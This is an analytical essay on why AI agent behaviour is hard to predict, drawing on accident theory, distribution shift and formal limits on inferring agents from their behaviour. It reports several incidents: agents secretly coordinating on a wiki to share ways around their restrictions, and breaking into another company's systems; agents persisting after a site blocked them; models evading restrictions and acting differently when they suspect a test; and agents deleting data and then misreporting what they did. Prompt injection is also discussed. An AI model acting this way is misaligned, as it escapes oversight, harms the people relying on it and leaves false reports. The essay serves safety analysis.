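In the spring of 2026, OpenAI ran many agents on timed tasks that involved looking up facts on the web. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, by the independent researchers who found the agents' messages, concludes that OpenAI meant the agents to read the internet but not to write to it. But from May 24, they left messages on DSEwiki, a German-language programming wiki with only 20 edits in the previous ten years. The researchers counted about 17,000 edits there and about 18,000 posts in all, under more than 3,700 names the agents gave themselves. The agents exchanged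 answers, sources and ways around their restrictions.

About 13,000 of the edits came in one week in June. Many agents had the same questions, so an answer posted by one could save another the work. A lone agent gains little by posting answers that nobody else reads, but every post makes the wiki more useful to the next agent that finds it. This may be why activity stayed fairly low for three weeks and then jumped. A test of one agent could have caught the forbidden writing, but not the sharing of answers, which takes at least two agents.

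The researchers could see only the posts. OpenAI holds the records of the agents' reasoning, which would give better evidence of why they acted as they did. The company acknowledged the episode in September. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the company said it had not disclosed the episode earlier because it had treated misalignment largely as a matter for research publications.

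In July 2026, other OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately communicated without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI believes this unplanned communication began as a generalization from multi-agent training (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, describes that training in Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"*. He says some models train alongside other agents, with tools for sending messages and encouragement to reach goals together. If OpenAI is right, the habit spread to settings without those tools, much as the goblins spread beyond the Nerdy personality. A developer could look for this habit by letting several copies of a model share a test environment.

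### A fleet at the zoo

A case from China looks similar, but the agents apparently didn't communicate. Between September 28 and October 8, 2026, Swarmchasers, a volunteer research group, recorded 2,818 attempts by agents on Tencent's cloud to get information from Amap, a map service owned by Tencent's rival Alibaba. One question was which entrance most visitors to Chengdu Zoo use. When Amap blocked their ordinary requests, the agents tried other routes, mostly without success. According to The Indian Express' *China's Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour*, Tencent said it was using the agents to evaluate other companies' models, had not intended this behaviour, and had found no evidence of coordination.

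Infobae's *Una flota de agentes de IA vinculada a Tencent recorrió los mapas* (2026) explains that the researchers call these agents a fleet and not a swarm because they did the same job in parallel with no sign of communication. Up to 15 worked at once, on questions about 213 places. Their behaviour doesn't require a group. An agent that keeps trying after a website has blocked it would probably do the same when tested alone, and the fleet repeated this behaviour many times.

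The total can still be hard to forecast, because copies of one model tend to go wrong together. Suppose $N$ agents each have a probability $p$ of misbehaving on a given day, and the correlation between any two of them is $\rho$. The expected number that misbehave is $Np$ whatever the correlation, but the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{Np(1-p)\,\big[1+(N-1)\rho\big]}$$

If each of 1,000 agents has a 2% chance of misbehaving on a given day, an average of 20 will misbehave each day. When the agents are independent, the standard deviation is about 4, and the daily number will nearly always fall between 10 and 30. A correlation of 0.05 between agents raises the standard deviation to about 32, so there could be many quiet days and a few on which a hundred agents misbehave. Agents can be correlated because copies of a model share the same training, and because a software update or a change to a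 popular website can affect all of them on the same morning.

Nobody knows how common either pattern is. In September, Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that Swarmchasers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including the wiki of a high-school chemistry class. Most finds were just a handful of posts, and many lacked independent confirmation. Volunteers can find only what agents leave in public, and they don't know how many agents left nothing, so they can't calculate a rate.

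### Are some accidents unavoidable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that certain systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. He developed the argument after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. It has four premises:

1. Every part of a large system sometimes fails, including its operators and its safety devices.
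2. In some systems, the parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see. Small failures can then combine into something nobody has thought of. Perrow called this interactive complexity.
3. In some systems, one event follows another quickly, with little slack and no easy way to pause. This is tight coupling, and it lets trouble spread before anyone understands it.
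4. Extra safeguards cannot remove the danger, because each is another part that can fail and interact with the rest.

Perrow concluded that a system with both interactive complexity and tight coupling will eventually have a serious accident. He called such accidents normal because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare.

A shop with several agents could become such a system. Suppose a courier's website wrongly lists 500 delivered parcels as lost. The refund agent repays the customers, and the stock agent orders 500 replacements. The accounts agent sees the cash balance fall and delays a payment to the courier, which then stops collecting the shop's parcels. Each agent responded reasonably to the information it had.

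The first premise is hard to deny for agents, which make mistakes even on short tasks. The second also fits them well, since a message in ordinary language can contain almost anything and the receiving agent may act on any of it. Whether the third holds depends on the shop's choices, such as whether it sends large batches of refunds at once or holds them until the next morning. Perrow also doesn't say how often accidents will happen. An unavoidable accident might happen once a year or once in three centuries, so even a long record without accidents would not refute the theory.

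Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others at the University of California, Berkeley, replied by studying organizations that seemed to meet Perrow's conditions but had few serious accidents. On American aircraft carriers, for example, jets land about a minute apart on a crowded, moving deck, and much of the crew is young and inexperienced. The researchers attributed the carriers' good safety record to the crews' habits of reporting small mistakes, having several people watch every landing, and letting the person who knows most take charge in an emergency, regardless of rank.

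The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of near misses with American nuclear weapons. He had expected the record to support the more optimistic theory, but found so many close calls that he thought Perrow's explained it better. The dispute is partly about what counts as evidence, because one side can credit the lack of a catastrophe to good management and the other to luck.

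Some of the carrier crews' habits would be hard to reproduce with agents. A second observer helps most when it is likely to notice what the first one missed, but another copy of the same model may miss the same things. People also have to notice small problems early. On the German wiki, four weeks passed between the agents' first successful post and the first visit the researchers could trace to OpenAI's offices, and the posting largely stopped the day after that visit.

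### When a group is easier to predict than its members

Interaction can also make agents more predictable. In the naming game, an observer guessing the first move of an agent with no preference among ten letters would be right about one time in ten. Once the group had settled on a convention, the observer would almost always be right, even though each agent still chose its tokens at random. Similarly, an observer can predict that nearly any driver will stop at a red light without knowing where that driver is going.

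A group's speed may also follow a regular pattern. Understanding AI reports an estimate by Toby Ord for groups of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol agents. It uses an economists' model in which the rate of work grows as $N^{\lambda}$ for $N$ agents. Ord puts $\lambda$ between 0.5 and 0.7, which is similar to human teams, so ten times as many agents would work three to five times as fast. This estimate is useful for planning a budget, but it doesn't predict which methods the agents will use.

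Designers can make groups more predictable by giving agents shared standards and slowing down their effects on each other. In the pricing loop, a common list price was enough to stop the runaway rise. Requiring a person to approve any price above $60 would also work, because it would pause the kettle's price rise on day 15. American stock exchanges have a similar rule, which halts trading for 15 minutes when the main share index falls 7% in a day. These measures answer Perrow's third premise well, because people decide how tightly to couple most of the systems they build.

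These safeguards also have drawbacks. If every seller's agent takes the list price from the same database and someone drops a zero, they will all offer a $40 kettle for $4. Delays sacrifice some of the speed that made agents attractive. Designers can also only slow down the connections they know about. OpenAI had apparently given the agents in the wiki case no way to contact each other, but they found one on a website that hardly anyone had edited in ten years.

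## Open environments: situations that no test contained

The agents on the German wiki found a way to exchange messages that apparently nobody at OpenAI had thought to test. Testers can prepare only for situations they think of, and an agent at work will meet others. The number and strangeness of those other situations depend on the environment.

### Closed and open environments

In a closed environment, such as chess, someone can list beforehand everything that could happen. Most serious chess games soon reach a position that nobody has played before, but the rules fix how each piece can move, and every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw. A chess program therefore has to handle new positions all the time, but never a new kind of situation. The shop's inbox is an open environment because anyone can write to it about anything and attach any file. What people write also changes with the products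 they buy, the law and the tricks going around.

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in which developers trained or tested an agent and those it meets in use. In its mildest form, the same kinds of situation turn up in different proportions. If requests of kind $k$ make up a share $w_k$ of the total, and the agent gets a fraction $e_k$ of them wrong, its overall error rate is

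$$R = \sum_k w_k e_k$$

The table applies this to made-up figures for a normal month and for a postal strike.

| Kind of request | Agent's error rate | Share in a normal month | Share during a strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged goods | 1% | 80% | 40% |
| Parcel never arrived | 3% | 15% | 50% |
| Everything else | 20% | 5% | 10% |
| Overall error rate | | 2.25% | 3.9% |

The agent handles each kind of request as well as before, but its overall error rate rises by almost three quarters. A shop that has measured the error rate for each kind of request can calculate the new overall rate from the new proportions, without retesting the agent.

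That calculation fails when a request combines familiar features in a new way, because nobody has measured $e_k$ for the combination. A customer might pay by gift card, send the kettle to a friend abroad, and pass on the friend's complaint that it came damaged. The shop may have tested gift cards, foreign addresses and second-hand complaints, but only one at a time. If requests differ in just 20 yes-or-no features, there are $2^{20}$ combinations, slightly more than the million requests the shop gets in a year. Eight well-chosen test emails can cover every combination of any two features, but they can miss a failure that requires three features at once.

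New kinds of things are even harder to anticipate, because the table has no row for them. A shop that began accepting photographs as proof of damage in 2015 had little reason to expect that customers might cheat by having software generate a convincing picture of a cracked kettle.

### Risk and Knightian uncertainty

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. Under risk, people know the possible outcomes and can estimate their probabilities, as an insurer can for house fires. Under uncertainty, now called Knightian uncertainty, they can't estimate the probabilities, often because they can't even list the outcomes. *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) argues that machine learning handles risk well but largely ignores Knightian uncertainty.

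Lehman and colleagues begin their argument with the field's standard mathematics, which assumes that the situations a system meets after training come from the same distribution as those it trained on. Researchers know that this is often false and have many ways of relaxing it, such as adding noise, varying the simulated world, or training a system on many tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones. But a person still has to choose the variations in advance, so the system becomes robust to what that person foresaw. Hard training can even make the system more fragile in other situations, because it does best in training by relying on there being no variations beyond the chosen ones. Lehman and colleagues compare this to an airplane that carries only enough fuel to reach its destination, which saves a little on every normal flight but leaves no reserve when a flight doesn't go as planned.

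The paper also describes a hypothetical agent that has learned to tell edible mushrooms from deadly ones by the size and thickness of the cap. The agent finds an unknown species that shares features with edible ones. A trained network may well classify the mushroom as edible because it resembles known edible ones, whereas a sensible forager would leave it alone. An alarm for unfamiliar inputs is only part of a solution, because the agent must still work out how to respond, and the right response depends on the situation.

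Evolution, by contrast, has produced creatures that can cope with unfamiliar surroundings. Zebra mussels reached the Great Lakes from Europe in the ballast tanks of ships and soon crowded out native species. Lehman and colleagues suggest that machine learning could imitate evolution by keeping many different solutions going and letting experience weed out the failures. But the mussels are one of evolution's successes, and most species that have ever lived are extinct. A shop can't run a thousand refund agents to find out which ones work, because the bad ones could ruin it.

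Some economists deny that the distinction is real. Milton Friedman held that we may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event. Lehman and colleagues respond with the example of a caveman, who has no concept of a computer and therefore no basis for estimating when someone will invent the graphics chip.

This is a good answer about particular events, but a weaker one about surprises in general. It is possible to estimate how often something unlisted will turn up without knowing what it will be. A formula due to Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good puts the chance that the next item is of a kind not yet seen at roughly

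$$\frac{\text{number of kinds seen exactly once}}{\text{number of items seen}}$$

If the shop's staff sort 10,000 emails by kind and 40 kinds appear only once, about 0.4% of the next emails, or about 11 a day, will be of a kind they have never seen. This estimate assumes that the mix of emails stays the same, so it could not have accounted for the arrival of image generators. It also doesn't measure how much harm a new kind of email will do.

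Language models weaken the mushroom example too. Their training data includes many warnings about eating unknown mushrooms, so they have learned something about handling the unfamiliar that a network trained on cap sizes could not. Lehman and colleagues accept that larger models have brought surprising abilities, but doubt that scale alone will solve the problem. An agent can have learned the right advice and still fail to follow it, as several have at work.

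### What careful tests leave out

Test tasks are usually short, because long ones are expensive to run and grade. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the consequences for a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited use inside OpenAI, the model got around restrictions in ways that existing tests had not caught, and the company paused access. One weakness was that models remembered their instructions less well as a run went on, which no short test could have revealed. OpenAI then turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to keep hold of its instructions, and added a monitor that follows each run from start to finish. When OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and what they missed was minor. This is encouraging evidence that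 the safeguards can catch failures like the earlier ones, but weaker evidence that they would catch other kinds.

Test systems, and the data in them, are also tidier than real ones. In a test system, every order has one customer, one address and a delivery date, while in the live system a date may be missing because a courier's scanner broke. When Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents with their own email accounts and chat channels for *Agents of Chaos*, they had to install missing software by hand, and scheduled tasks often failed to start.

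People can also put an agent in situations that no test contained. A tester who wants to know whether an agent protects private information will probably ask for some. One of Shapira and colleagues' agents refused such a request when a stranger asked for the social security number in its owner's email. But when the stranger made the more ordinary request for the whole email, the agent sent it, including the social security number, bank account and medical details.

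An agent may also recognize a test and behave differently because of it. Suppose it recognizes 90% of tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 1% of the cases it takes to be real. Its misbehavior rate in tests will then be 0.1%, a tenth of the rate in use, and running more of the same tests will not correct this underestimate.

Models do sometimes consider whether they are being tested. In the *Agents of Chaos* study, a researcher emailed two agents and pretended to be their owner. One replied that if this was a test of whether it would fall for such tricks, it wouldn't. The reply doesn't show that a real impostor would have had more success. In September 2025, Anthropic reported stronger evidence that suspecting a test can change a model's behaviour. Its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes remarked during tests that it seemed to be in one, and when researchers suppressed the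 model's internal signs of that suspicion, misbehaviour rose in some cases. An agent could also mistake a live database for a practice copy and treat it carelessly.

### Six failures compared

The table lists six failures and, for each, what people asked for, what the system did, what people had expected, and what was new about the situation.

| Case | Request | What happened | Expectation | What was new |
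|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's office shop, spring 2025 | Run a small shop profitably | The agent sold metal cubes below cost and briefly claimed to be human | A profit or an ordinary loss | Far more customers who haggled for fun; the claim remains unexplained |
| The same shop, later in 2025 | Fix a price now for onions in January | Two agents agreed to a contract that US law forbids | Lawful trade | A combination of familiar things |
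| *Agents of Chaos*, early 2026 | Keep a secret and delete an email | The agent wiped its own email set-up | Deletion or a refusal | A combination of familiar things |
| Replit, July 2025 | Change nothing without permission | The agent deleted a live database | No changes | A combination of familiar things |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Software work | The model reportedly deleted files and databases | OpenAI had warned of risks | Unclear |
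| Waymo, November 2026 | Drive on freeways | Three cars entered a closed construction zone | An earlier update would prevent this | Very little |

The shop was a refrigerator with some baskets and a tablet for payment, in Anthropic's San Francisco office. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock, set prices and answered customers, who were Anthropic's staff. Anthropic reports that the agent turned down $100 for six cans of a drink that sell for $15 online, and for a time told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It also gave discounts to nearly anyone who pressed for one, which Anthropic attributes to the model's training as a helpful assistant. Few shops have mainly customers who press for discounts, though a normal shop has some.

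On March 31, 2025, the agent described a conversation with an employee who didn't exist and claimed to have signed a contract at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning, it announced that it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. It returned to normal after noticing the date and inventing a meeting in which someone had attributed its behavior to an April Fool's joke. Nobody has explained why the agent behaved this way.

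Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the second phase, which used newer models and better tools. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, and its instructions required it to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, partly because the staff who bought from it had grown tired of haggling. Anthropic therefore invited reporters at The Wall Street Journal to try both the old and new set-ups. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, the reporters talked the agent into giving away snacks and a PlayStation 5.

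The onion contract is the clearest case of a new combination. Shops buy onions, and they agree on prices in advance, but a 1958 American law bans this kind of contract specifically for onions. Neither the shop agent nor a second agent that Anthropic had added as its chief executive flagged a problem, and both ran on the same model. A staff member who knew about the law stopped the deal.

The experiment continued outside the office. Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the project, reported in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that none of its vending agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly stepped in. In 2026 it gave an agent called Luna a store to run in San Francisco. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reports that Luna decides what to sell and how much to charge.

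In the *Agents of Chaos* case, a stranger emailed an agent a made-up password, asked it to keep the secret, and then asked it to delete the email. The agent had no tool for deleting emails. After the stranger kept pressing, it suggested resetting its whole email account, and it asked the stranger, not its owner, to confirm. The reset destroyed the owner's email set-up but left the message on the email provider's server, while the agent reported that the secret was gone. The later events were closer to a new kind of situation than the reset was. A day after the reset, the agent wrote about it on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The day after that, the researchers learned that another agent had put this one on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials.

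Replit sells an agent that builds software for people who may not be able to program. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin wrote on social media that the agent had deleted his project's live database, although he had told it to change nothing without permission. It then told him that the data could not be restored, which was false. As with the email reset, the user could not trust the agent's account of what it had done.

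The evidence about GPT-5.6 is much thinner. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss*, an entry in a public database of AI incidents, states that the model deleted files or whole databases belonging to several developers. The entry is an AI-generated summary of press reports and doesn't establish how often this happened or what permissions the developers had given the model.

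No other AI system at work in an open environment has records as thorough as those of Waymo's cars, although the cars are not language models with tools. On six occasions in April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones. On May 18, seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo's filing with the American road-safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), says the software either failed to recognize the zone or put avoiding other freeway hazards first. Cones and freeway hazards are both familiar, and the second cause concerns how the software weighed them together. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and had updated all those in driverless use by June 29.

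On November 5, three cars drove into another construction zone, a hazard Waymo knew very well by then. The next day, a car tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The summer's update had improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles, but the filing mentions this improvement only for places that a car identifies as a construction zone.

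None of these failures clearly involved a new kind of situation. People could have written a test for each one if they had thought of it, and Waymo had thought of its own case. Lehman and colleagues may be right that agents would do badly in situations no one could foresee, but these failures are poor evidence for that, because the possibilities were familiar and too numerous to test.

### Ordinary bugs?

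Many of these problems look like carelessness. Replit's agent could delete a live database because nothing blocked its access, and the company promised to separate live data from development data. Shapira and colleagues didn't restrict which commands their agents could run, and gave some of them administrator rights. They describe their system as early and don't claim that its faults can't be fixed. Anthropic's shop stopped losing money after the agent got better tools and a checklist. A sceptic can reasonably conclude that most of these problems call for better engineering rather than a theory of uncertainty.

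But the owner could have known about the engineering fault, a missing delete tool, without having any reason to expect what the agent did. An ordinary email program that lacks a delete function shows an error message or no button at all. The agent looked for another way to satisfy the request and ended up wiping the account. Careless permissions determine how much damage an agent can do, but not what it will try.

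Shapira and colleagues distinguish faults that better engineering can probably fix from those that may need a different design. They put prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an agent in material it reads, in the second group. A model receives its owner's orders and a stranger's email as tokens in one text, with no reliable mark to separate them. Such attacks don't always succeed. One agent turned down more than 14 versions of a request that included fake system commands. When the same researcher asked each of two agents built on the same model to move a file, one refused and the other complied. Shapira and colleagues were looking for examples and did not estimate how often agents fail.

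Carelessness is a weaker explanation for Waymo's failures. The company knew about the problem, identified causes, took its cars off the freeways and changed the software before the cars failed again. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the state's motor vehicle department stressed that the November incidents followed these corrections. Even if the fault counts as a bug, a well-funded team that had been warned about it evidently could not be sure of removing it.

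### Counting crashes instead of listing them

Even so, Waymo has the best evidence that people can predict how a system will perform in an open environment. Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is 841 fewer, which implies about 1,026 for human drivers and 185 for Waymo. Nobody could have predicted each of those crashes, but chance would typically change a count of 185 by only about $\sqrt{185}$, or 14. Allowing for twice that, the reduction is probably between 79% and 85%, if the figure for human drivers is right.

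Waymo reports 55 fewer serious-injury crashes, a reduction of 95%. That leaves only about three crashes, so few that the long-run reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%.

These are the company's own figures, but an independent study also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group that insurers fund, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Jacobs reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and people had 4.06, counting only crashes serious enough to report to the police. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups drove on different mixes of roads. Half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles an hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes.

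The results also varied by city. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo's cars crashed 35% less often than human drivers in San Francisco, compared with 71% less often in Los Angeles and 76% in Phoenix. Austin was the exception, with a crash rate 4% above the human one, but Waymo had driven few miles there. A forecast for San Francisco based on the Phoenix record would have greatly overestimated the reduction in crashes.

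Freeways were a larger change for Waymo, which began carrying passengers on them in California only in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. The company's earlier safety comparisons used human crash rates for surface streets, and even a huge number of miles on city streets gives little information about how a car will handle cones across a freeway lane. An excellent average can also hide a recurring failure. In Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of driverless cars, warns that summary figures can play down unusual cases and minor incidents. The freeway incidents in November injured nobody, so they would not have appeared in the count of injury crashes.

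The number of accidents can also rise while the accident rate falls. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, while crashes per million miles were falling.

The shop could keep similar records for its refund agent, but the agent's errors would be harder to notice than crashes with injuries, because a customer who is wrongly denied a refund may shop elsewhere without complaining. To estimate the agent's error rate, the staff would have to check a random sample of finished cases, including those that nobody complained about.

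## What past behaviour can and cannot establish

Suppose the shop goes beyond checking a sample and keeps an accurate record of every case its refund agent has handled and how each one turned out. Then it hires a new courier, whose system marks every parcel as delivered as soon as it leaves the warehouse. This is a distribution shift, and the shop wants to know how the agent will now treat customers who write that their parcel never came.

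In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out what an observer could prove about an agent in a new situation from a perfect record of its past behaviour. Writers on AI also use three older arguments, about computer programs, complex systems and superior intelligence, to conclude that nobody can fully predict an advanced AI.

### Two explanations for one record

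Bellot and colleagues at Google DeepMind treat an agent as if it had a world model, an internal account of what causes what. They write this model as a set of equations, one for each variable, such as a patient's blood pressure or recovery. Each equation gives the variable's value in terms of other variables and unobserved factors. To work out what happens when someone fixes blood pressure at a certain level, they replace its equation with that level and leave the other equations unchanged.

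They assume that the agent makes the decision with the best average result in its world model. They also assume that the agent is grounded, meaning that its world model gives the right probabilities for the results of every decision in the environment where people have observed the agent.

In one example, a medical agent chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Each patient's blood pressure is at one of two levels, and patients fall into five equally common types that nobody can tell apart directly. Some patients then start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at level 1. The table shows who recovers without the second drug, and who would recover on it according to two world models the agent might have. Each cell gives the result with treatment 0, then with treatment 1.

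| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Recovers normally (0 / 1) | On the second drug, model A (0 / 1) | On the second drug, model B (0 / 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level 1 | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 2 | Level 0 | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
| 3 | Level 0 | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| 4 | Level 1 | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 5 | Level 0 | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
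| Share who recover | | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.4 |

Both models match everything in the third column, so both fit the record. But an agent with model A would give treatment 1 to patients on the second drug (0.8 against 0.2), while an agent with model B would give them treatment 0 (0.8 against 0.4). The models differ only on types 2, 3 and 5, whose blood pressure nobody has seen at level 1, so data from more patients of the usual kind would not help to tell the models apart.

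### When a record rules something out

Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable in a new situation if an observer can prove that there is at least one decision it won't take. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out every decision but one. Weak predictability may be enough for a principal if the observer can rule out the dangerous decision.

The medical agent is not even weakly predictable. In the record, 40% of patients already have blood pressure at level 1. Treatment 1 cures all of these and treatment 0 cures half, which gives treatment 1 a lead of 0.2 across all patients. The other 60% could add anything from −0.6 to +0.6, so the agent might believe that treatment 1's lead on the second drug is anywhere between −0.4 and 0.8. Since that range includes both negative and positive values, the agent could choose either treatment.

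Theorem 1 in the paper extends this reasoning to any grounded agent and any variable that someone fixes. To rule out a decision $d^*$, the observer needs an alternative $d$ that would still do better on the least favourable assumption, which is that in all the situations nobody has observed, $d$ fails and $d^*$ succeeds. When each result is simply a success or a failure, and the agent knows nothing else about the case, the condition is

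$$P_d(\text{success and } z) \;>\; P_{d^*}(\text{success and } z) + 1 - P_{d^*}(z)$$

Here $z$ is the value at which someone fixes the variable. $P_{d^*}(z)$ is how often the variable had that value anyway when the agent chose $d^*$, and the other two terms count only the successes among such cases. The condition is exact, because whenever it fails, there are two world models that fit the record but differ on which decision is better.

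If the decision doesn't affect the variable, the condition can hold only when the variable already had the value $z$ in more than half of past cases. With the medical agent's cure rates, more than two thirds of patients would need to have level 1 as their usual blood pressure. The shop may be in a better position. If 95% of past customers who claimed that nothing came already had a record marked "delivered", the shop could rule out a decision when an alternative had done better by about 5.3 percentage points or more in those cases. Past behaviour is therefore a better guide to a change that makes the usual situation universal than to one that makes a rare situation common.

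Bellot and colleagues also show that observing the agent in several environments can narrow the range. But if the shop gives its agent only a vague warning that something about the delivery records has changed, the agent might interpret it in any way, so the observer can't rule out any decision, however long the record of its past behaviour.

An agent's behaviour can't settle some questions about its motives. One is whether, according to the agent's own world model, a customer would have fared equally well as a member of a different group. Bellot and colleagues prove that any record of the agent's behaviour is consistent with a wide range of answers, always including perfect fairness. An observer therefore can't prove from the record alone that the agent means to treat people unfairly, or that it comes close to treating them fairly.

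### Are the assumptions too generous?

Real agents are not perfectly grounded and don't always choose the best option according to their world models, so they are harder to predict than agents that meet both assumptions. If the medical agent's probabilities can be off by up to 0.1 on a standard measure, the lowest possible lead for treatment 1 falls from −0.4 to −0.55. It falls to −0.64 if the agent pursues its own notion of health and the observer knows only that this notion agrees with at least 90% of measured recoveries. If the observer knows nothing about how the agent's notion of health relates to measured recovery, the lead could be as low as −1, and the record is useless.

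If an agent samples its actions, showing that it gives an action a low score doesn't prove that it will never take that action. The refund agent gave its lowest score to paying at once, but at temperature 1 it would still have done so about 4% of the time.

The theorem also assumes that every world model that fits the record is possible, however odd, which makes the observer's task harder than it usually is. In model B, patients of type 3 respond to treatment 0 whatever their blood pressure, but patients of type 2 normally respond only to treatment 1, and respond only to treatment 0 when they are on the second drug. A doctor might think this very unlikely, and an observer who knew how similar agents had behaved could estimate how likely each model is. Bellot and colleagues show that even partial knowledge of what causes what narrows the range of possibilities. Their theorem limits what an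 observer can prove, but a forecaster who needs only probabilities can often do better.

Probabilities estimated from past behaviour can be badly wrong. Dubiński and colleagues trained a GPT-4o model partly on insecure code, and it gave misaligned answers in Python format. Someone who had seen only its ordinary answers would have had little reason to expect this.

### Looking inside the model

Bellot and colleagues attribute the uncertainty to the observer not knowing the mechanisms that produce a decision, so their limit doesn't apply to someone who can inspect them. A developer has every number in the model and could in principle find out whether it contains something like model A or model B.

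Researchers can work out only some of what a model's internal numbers represent, such as the malicious-character feature that Wang and colleagues found. A shop that rents its model from a provider usually can't inspect those numbers at all.

The shop can more simply test how the agent would handle the new courier by taking a copy of the agent, marking every order in a test system as delivered, and seeing what the copy does. This requires no extrapolation, and the theorem doesn't rule it out. It works only for changes that somebody has thought of, and only if the agent behaves in the test as it would in use.

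The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved more than seventy years ago that no method can check the behaviour of every program, even with perfect access to the code.

### Rice's theorem

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, studied programs that produce sets of whole numbers. He proved that if some of these sets have a property and others don't, no general method can decide for every program whether the set it produces has that property. Computer scientists apply the same reasoning to other kinds of program behaviour.

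No checker can read every program and correctly determine whether it will ever pay out more than $1,000. If one could, someone could take any calculation and write a program that first runs it, without access to money, and then pays $1,001. This program pays only if the calculation finishes, so the checker would also determine whether any given calculation will finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for all calculations.

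*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the theorem to the question of whether an AI system will always meet a given standard. The paper also describes a program designed to defeat any checker by running the checker on its own code and misbehaving if the checker classifies it as safe.

The theorem applies only to a checker that must be right about every program. Rice noted that there would be "special methods for particular functions". Anyone can verify the shop's old refund form, for example, by reading a few lines of code. Melo and colleagues therefore recommend building AI systems from parts with proven properties, instead of building an arbitrary system and then trying to prove it safe.

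A language model is also more limited than the programs in Rice's theorem. A network of fixed size always finishes its calculation, and if its input has a maximum length, someone could in principle check every possible input. For emails of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, that would mean checking $10^{5000}$ emails, which no computer could ever do. The obstacle for real agents is therefore the amount of computation required, and Rice's theorem has little to do with it.

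An agent runs a model in a loop, which removes the guarantee that it will finish. Melo and colleagues point out that limiting the number of steps restores this guarantee, and say that if a system always stops, its other properties can, in principle, be checked. That is true only if the system's inputs are also limited. Rice showed that his result still applies to programs that always finish, because there are infinitely many inputs and a program may fail on one that nobody has tested.

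Melo and colleagues describe an alternative, which is to filter the model's output. If the payment system refuses any single payment above $1,000, that limit holds no matter what the model does, so nobody has to predict its behaviour. A filter against wrongful refunds would be much harder to build, because it would need a definition of "wrongful" that a program could apply to every case.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that people can verify one fixed, finite system. But when systems rewrite themselves, no algorithm can tell, for every system and every way of changing it, whether a safety property will survive the next change. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only systems that have stopped developing can have a lasting certificate of safety.

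That conclusion is too strong if it applies to each system separately, because engineers could design a particular system to accept only changes that come with a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita discusses such safeguards but counts them as sacrifices of generality, speed or exactness. The shop can still use a more modest point from the argument, that a certificate covers only the version someone checked and the provider's next update needs a new one.

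Researchers also disagree about how widely Rice's theorem applies. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, uses a different formal account of what it means for a machine to have a trait, such as being intelligent, contained or moral. Fox concludes that the theorem cannot in general settle whether people could decide which machines have these traits. This contradicts an earlier paper by Alfonseca and colleagues.

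### Computational irreducibility

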